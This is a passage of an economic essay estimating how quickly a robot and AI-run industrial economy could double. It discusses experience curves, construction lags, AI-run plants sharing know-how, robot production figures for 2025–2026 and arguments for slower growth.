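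For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robot population would take to double for the first time, with present-day machines and abundant AI labour. Their first calculation uses the output of American manufacturers, who produce about half a dollar of value a year for each dollar of physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. Their second calculation uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens it again to about one year.

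Their appendix is less consistent than this suggests, because it ends by putting the first real-world doublings at "a few years". Every later date in their model moves in proportion to this starting figure.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar answer from more detailed data. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment and buildings each one held. From these he calculated that if robots did all the work and the industries reinvested all their output, the whole system would double in size roughly every year. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first calculation.

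Binder's result assumes no improvement in technology, so an automated economy could keep doubling every year without moving down any experience curve, as long as it had the materials and energy. Experience curves affect how much the growth would speed up.

Robots are also a small part of the total. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder assumes that both robots and computing cost ten times as much, and the economy still doubles in just over two years, even if factories run no more hours than they do now. A poor learning rate for robots would matter less than a poor one for buildings, machine tools and power plants.

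### What the experience-curve data measure

Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, the robot population will grow twice as fast. They therefore need to know how many times production must double to halve the cost. They say that they have no trustworthy data for robots, so they borrow figures from other fields. The last column converts them into learning rates:

| Field | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
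|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Industrial robots | 1 | 50% |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% |

They conclude that the robot population would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The middle of that range, three doublings, nearly matches Wright's 80 percent curve, on which cost halves after about three doublings of cumulative output. Rocket launches show a similar pattern. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a recent paper, finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space falls by 0.34 percent for each 1 percent increase in the total payload launched, so cost halves after about three doublings of payload.

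The rows for the whole economy, agriculture and Moore's law count doublings of cumulative research, not cumulative output. They come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studied how much research it takes to keep technology improving. Davidson and Hadshar argue that research on robots would roughly double whenever the robot population did. That may be reasonable, but it adds an assumption. Counting research instead of output also explains why Moore's law looks so extreme. The hardware row, which counts units and covers products such as transistors and memory chips, has no figure below one doubling.

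The robot row comes from an investment firm. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, put the learning rate at roughly 50 percent and forecast sales of 3.4 million industrial robots in 2025. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms that year. A learning rate predicts cost from output, so the missed sales forecast does not disprove it, but the firm does not publish the data behind its estimate.

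The other rows come from Nagy and colleagues, who studied 62 technologies. Output mostly grew steadily, so a law based on time predicted costs almost as well as Wright's law, which is based on production. They also tried a formula that combined time and production, but dropped it because it predicted badly despite fitting past data well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison between the two laws and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

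Whether costs fall because of time or output matters little in an ordinary industry, but it matters in a very fast expansion. Suppose an industry's output doubles every seven years, its cost halves every three doublings, and experience and time contribute equally, as they did in the wartime records. If output instead doubles every year, each doubling brings only one year of the improvement that comes with time, rather than seven. Cost then takes more than five doublings to halve, and close to six if growth is much faster. AI systems might also speed up the time-related improvement by doing research, which would partly offset this effect.

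Another problem is that experience curves do not separate savings in labour from savings in capital. Once robots have made labour cheap, saving more of it does little to speed up growth. Most past progress in manufacturing has saved labour by adding machinery. Binder calculates in *Part 3* how fast American capital could have reproduced itself in different years if labour had been free, and finds that the rate has more than halved since 1947, over seventy years in which labour requirements fell. Engineers who no longer had to save labour would presumably look for savings in capital instead, but past experience curves do not measure how quickly they would find them.

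### When each doubling is faster than the last

If the first doubling takes T years and the doubling time halves after every k doublings, then

time for all doublings = T × (1 + 2^(−1/k) + 2^(−2/k) + …) = T / (1 − 2^(−1/k))

The sum is finite because each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. With a first doubling of one year:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | First ten doublings | Length of the tenth | Limit for all doublings, including the first |
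|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks | 7.7 years |

If the first doubling took three years instead, the limits would be 6, 14.5 and 23 years.

The number of robots cannot become infinite in 4.8 years, so the model must fail at some point. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots if 5 percent of incoming sunlight went to running them and each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times as many as had been built when they wrote, so getting there takes 30 doublings. By then, according to the model, the population would double in a few days if k is 5, several hours if k is 3, and less than a second if k is 1. No factory could work that fast. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as a more realistic limit, because fruit fly populations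 can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The model probably fails much earlier, because cheaper robots alone do not shorten the time needed to double everything else. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other capital could hold growth back if it improved more slowly. In Binder's calculations, buildings and similar structures make up about 36 percent of the capital. If buildings cost as much as before and everything else became free, a one-year doubling time could not fall below about four months.

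### How construction time limits growth

A new factory produces nothing until it is finished, so suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. With k = 3, the expansion reaches that limit after six doublings, which take 3.6 years. Growth is then an ordinary exponential, with one doubling every three months, and all 30 doublings take 9.6 years instead of 4.8.

Construction time need not impose such a strict limit, because cheap enough capital would let existing factories start building several times their own capacity at once. Binder's model in *Part 3* allows for this. If capital would grow at the rate r without any delay, and new capital becomes useful only after a fixed lag, the actual growth rate g satisfies

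g = r × e^(−g × lag)

The faster the economy grows, the smaller it was when it started building the capital that comes into use today. With a three-month lag, the effect is:

| Doubling time without the lag | Doubling time with the lag |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.9 months |
| 3 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 months |
| 1 week | 1.2 months |
| 1 day | 3 weeks |

At today's costs the lag hardly matters. Later it dominates the doubling time, so making capital seven times cheaper would cut the figure in the first column from a week to a day but reduce the doubling time by less than half. If costs level off, growth is exactly exponential. If they keep falling along an experience curve, growth keeps accelerating, but too slowly to produce the simpler model's impossible result.

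AI systems could shorten the lag. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish typical structures in three to six months. Some delays are physical, such as the two weeks or so that precast concrete takes to cure and the roughly 90 days that a silicon wafer currently spends in an advanced chip plant. Binder estimates that the fastest sustainable doubling time is four to eight months, allowing for such delays and for cheaper production methods that already exist or existed in the past.

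### A lower curve or a steeper one

All these figures use learning rates from industries run by people. AI systems might learn more from each robot they build. Davidson and Hadshar debated with readers of their note whether this would lower the experience curve once or make it permanently steeper.

If an AI system learned ten times as much from every unit, it would need a tenth as many units to reach any given cost. The curve would be lower but have the same slope. If the slope itself became twice as steep, the growth rate would double after every 1.5 doublings instead of every three. The table gives the doubling time in months at different stages:

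| Growth in the robot population so far | Ordinary learning | Ten times as much per unit | Half as many doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 8-fold | 6 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 64-fold | 3 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 512-fold | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Limit for all doublings | 4.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |

The one-time gain gives faster growth until the population has grown tenfold, after which the steeper slope does. In both cases most of the total time passes during the early doublings, so the expansion finishes sooner with the one-time gain.

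The third column assumes that AI can also learn ten times as much from the robots people have already built. If it learns more only from new units, the first doubling still takes a year, and the limit is about 2.9 years instead of 2.2.

The argument for a one-time change is that a steeper slope would require the AI's advantage over people to keep growing. If the slope were twice as steep, then after output had grown a thousandfold, the AI would have to be learning about a thousand times as much per unit as people would. There is no obvious reason for its lead to keep widening. A company that learns faster than its competitors may appear to be on a steeper curve for a while, until the effect of its better start fades.

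The argument for a steeper slope is that some methods of learning do more than cut the number of trials by a fixed factor. An engineer who can calculate the load on a bridge may get it right the first time, whereas builders who rely on trial and error might need many failures. People may also stop improving a product when a more capable system could continue. Past that point, the ratio between them grows without limit, even if the AI stays on the original curve.

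The two sides nearly agreed that people could reach a limit that AI would not. They also accepted that a series of one-time gains would look like a steeper slope. It is safer to assume that AI would lower the curve rather than steepen it, because in the search models a fixed advantage per attempt does not change the slope. Pisano's comparison of drug processes suggests that the gain would vary by industry, since laboratory experiments helped only where scientists already understood the process well.

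### What AI-run plants could copy

A company can install the same AI system in a hundred plants, while an experienced crew can work in only one place at a time. The copies do not retire, transfer under seniority rules or get out of practice during a slump. A software update might still make a robot worse at an old task, but the company could restore the earlier version.

In a fast expansion, sharing experience between plants would reduce costs more than preventing forgetting. At the L-1011's retention factor and with output doubling every year, preventing forgetting would reduce cost on an 80 percent curve by only about 16 percent. If 100 identical plants on that curve, each with the same past output, pooled everything they had learned, their costs would be 77 percent lower than if each learned only from its own production. Even if only a tenth of each plant's experience were useful elsewhere,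 costs would be 54 percent lower.

Copying would also determine whether an industry-wide experience curve holds when growth comes from new plants. If every plant had to learn from scratch, doubling the number of plants would not lower the average cost. Companies now avoid this by sending managers and skilled workers to new sites, but they can run out of people to send.

How much a plant could copy depends on where the know-how is:

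| Know-how in | What AI-run plants could copy | What each plant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' skill | Control software for a standard robot | Adjustments for wear and for differences between robots |
| Routines | Schedules, inspection rules and records of past faults | Procedures for local conditions |
| Equipment | Designs and settings | Time and materials to make, install and calibrate it |
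| Suppliers | Specifications, and software if suppliers share it | Supplier capacity and consistent parts |
| The site | Building plans | Power, transport and suitable ground |

The first row depends on robots that can switch jobs easily, which has become more realistic. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* reports that manufacturers can now move some factory robots to a different job by changing their code, while older robots were built for a single activity. At the automobile plant, a second shift of new workers matched the first almost immediately by using the same line. An AI system could also carry over the first crew's skill, but a new plant would not have the same line until someone built it.

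Small physical differences between plants could make a copied solution fail. The component placer that failed on light yellow circuit boards had worked perfectly on green ones, and software copied from a plant with green boards would have failed in the same way. Companies could reduce the problem by making plants as alike as possible and measuring more of what happens in them.

Identical plants also repeat one another's mistakes. If an AI system wrongly accepted an oversized gap in one fuselage, every copy of the system would accept the same gap, and no plant would be using a different method that could reveal the error. The company would have to vary its methods deliberately to keep finding better ones.

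### Robot production in late 2026

Current production is growing very fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output for 2025 and the trend since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
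| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Counts of humanoid robots vary. Fortune (2026) cites just over 13,000 shipped in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and a forecast of 60,000 for the year. The forecast also puts shipments at 500,000 in 2030. That would mean doubling about every 16 months, much more slowly than now. One company, AgiBot, went from 5,000 robots in total to 10,000 in about three months, according to Liao in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*.

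How the robots are used is less clear. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* attributes more than 60 percent to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. The two may be classifying the same sales differently, since a robot hired out to dance at a shopping centre is in both commercial use and entertainment. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work and that the current growth trend is probably anomalous.

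RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* reports that one leading maker's average robot price fell from roughly $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. If the maker's cumulative output doubled every six months, as world production did, that is a learning rate of about 26 percent. However, RethinkX is an enthusiastic advocate of automation, and an average price also falls when a company sells more small models, such as Unitree's child-sized G1, which costs around $13,500. Unitree reported a profit of 278 million yuan on revenue of 1.7 billion yuan for 2025, so it does not appear to be selling at a loss to keep prices low.

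Shipments and prices do not measure reliability, which a self-expanding industry would need. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock. If the robot worked at half the speed of a person and was out of service a third of the time, payback would take 18 weeks, not counting repairs. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists safety, energy efficiency, technical complexity and the quality of training data among the obstacles to widespread use of humanoids.

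### The case for slower growth

The economists Jones and Tonetti make the most fundamental argument against rapid growth. In their model, an economy performs many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, so the slowest tasks limit total output. If a project takes ten hours of work that machines can do and ten that only people can do, infinitely fast machines would only halve the time. Jones and Tonetti based their model on American data for the past 70 years and simulated continued automation. In the simulation, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration they predict, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

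They warn that the results are very preliminary and that the weakest part is their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation. The slow growth also depends on people continuing to do many tasks for decades. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. In the doubling model with k = 3, that much growth takes about three years. His reply is weaker if the remaining task needs rare skills that most of the released workers lack. It applies better to factories than to the whole economy, since an expanding machine sector does not need to automate teaching or childcare.

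A more practical objection is that an economy cannot start with the mix of industries that grows fastest. The United States, for example, has many restaurants and offices but few factories that make machine tools. Binder accepts this objection. In his simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

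Denain and Rivière are more cautious about robots, although they assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. They estimate how many humanoids the world could be making three years after a huge increase in demand at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main shortage would be of reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into the force needed to move a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. Hands with many joints would need far more.

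Reducers do not require the extreme precision of computer chips, so Denain and Rivière expect that a strong increase in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times. Chip production may be harder to expand. In the discussion under *Part 1*, one reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year could become the main bottleneck, either at first or after several doublings. Binder answered that chip plants are too small a share of the required capital to slow growth much, but he had not investigated them in detail. His answer addresses the cost of chip plants but not the reader's objection, which is about whether money can speed up the expansion of such a complicated supply chain.

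Wartime production has sometimes grown very fast. American output of fighter aircraft rose 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, a doubling time of about eight months, and output of synthetic rubber grew even faster. Much of this growth came from converting car factories and redirecting workers and materials. An expansion of the whole industrial base could begin the same way, but it would eventually run out of other factories to convert.

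Learning also takes time. Adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up improvement only to a point, because there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes, according to a discussion published by Epoch AI. An AI system could analyze a failed part in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the part to fail. Faults that appear late could force the industry to repair or replace a large share of the robots it had built, though they would not stop growth. Accelerated wear tests and better simulation would help with faults that engineers thought to look for.

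Depletion also works against learning, because miners use the best deposits first. Binder estimates that after the first several doublings, mining the same amount of copper, nickel, lead or zinc would take two to three times as much capital, and mining the same amount of iron about one and a half times as much. This would barely affect total growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a larger problem, since building four times today's capital would use up most of the oil. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

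Expansion might also be slower by choice, if people consumed most of what robots made or governments restricted the factories. Binder argues that competition between countries would make restrictions hard to maintain, and that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. A forum introduction to Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, raises the broader objection that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's tables record what industries need to produce, and the conclusion that output would double every year depends on AI and robots being able to do all of that work. Binder says current AI systems are not close to that point.
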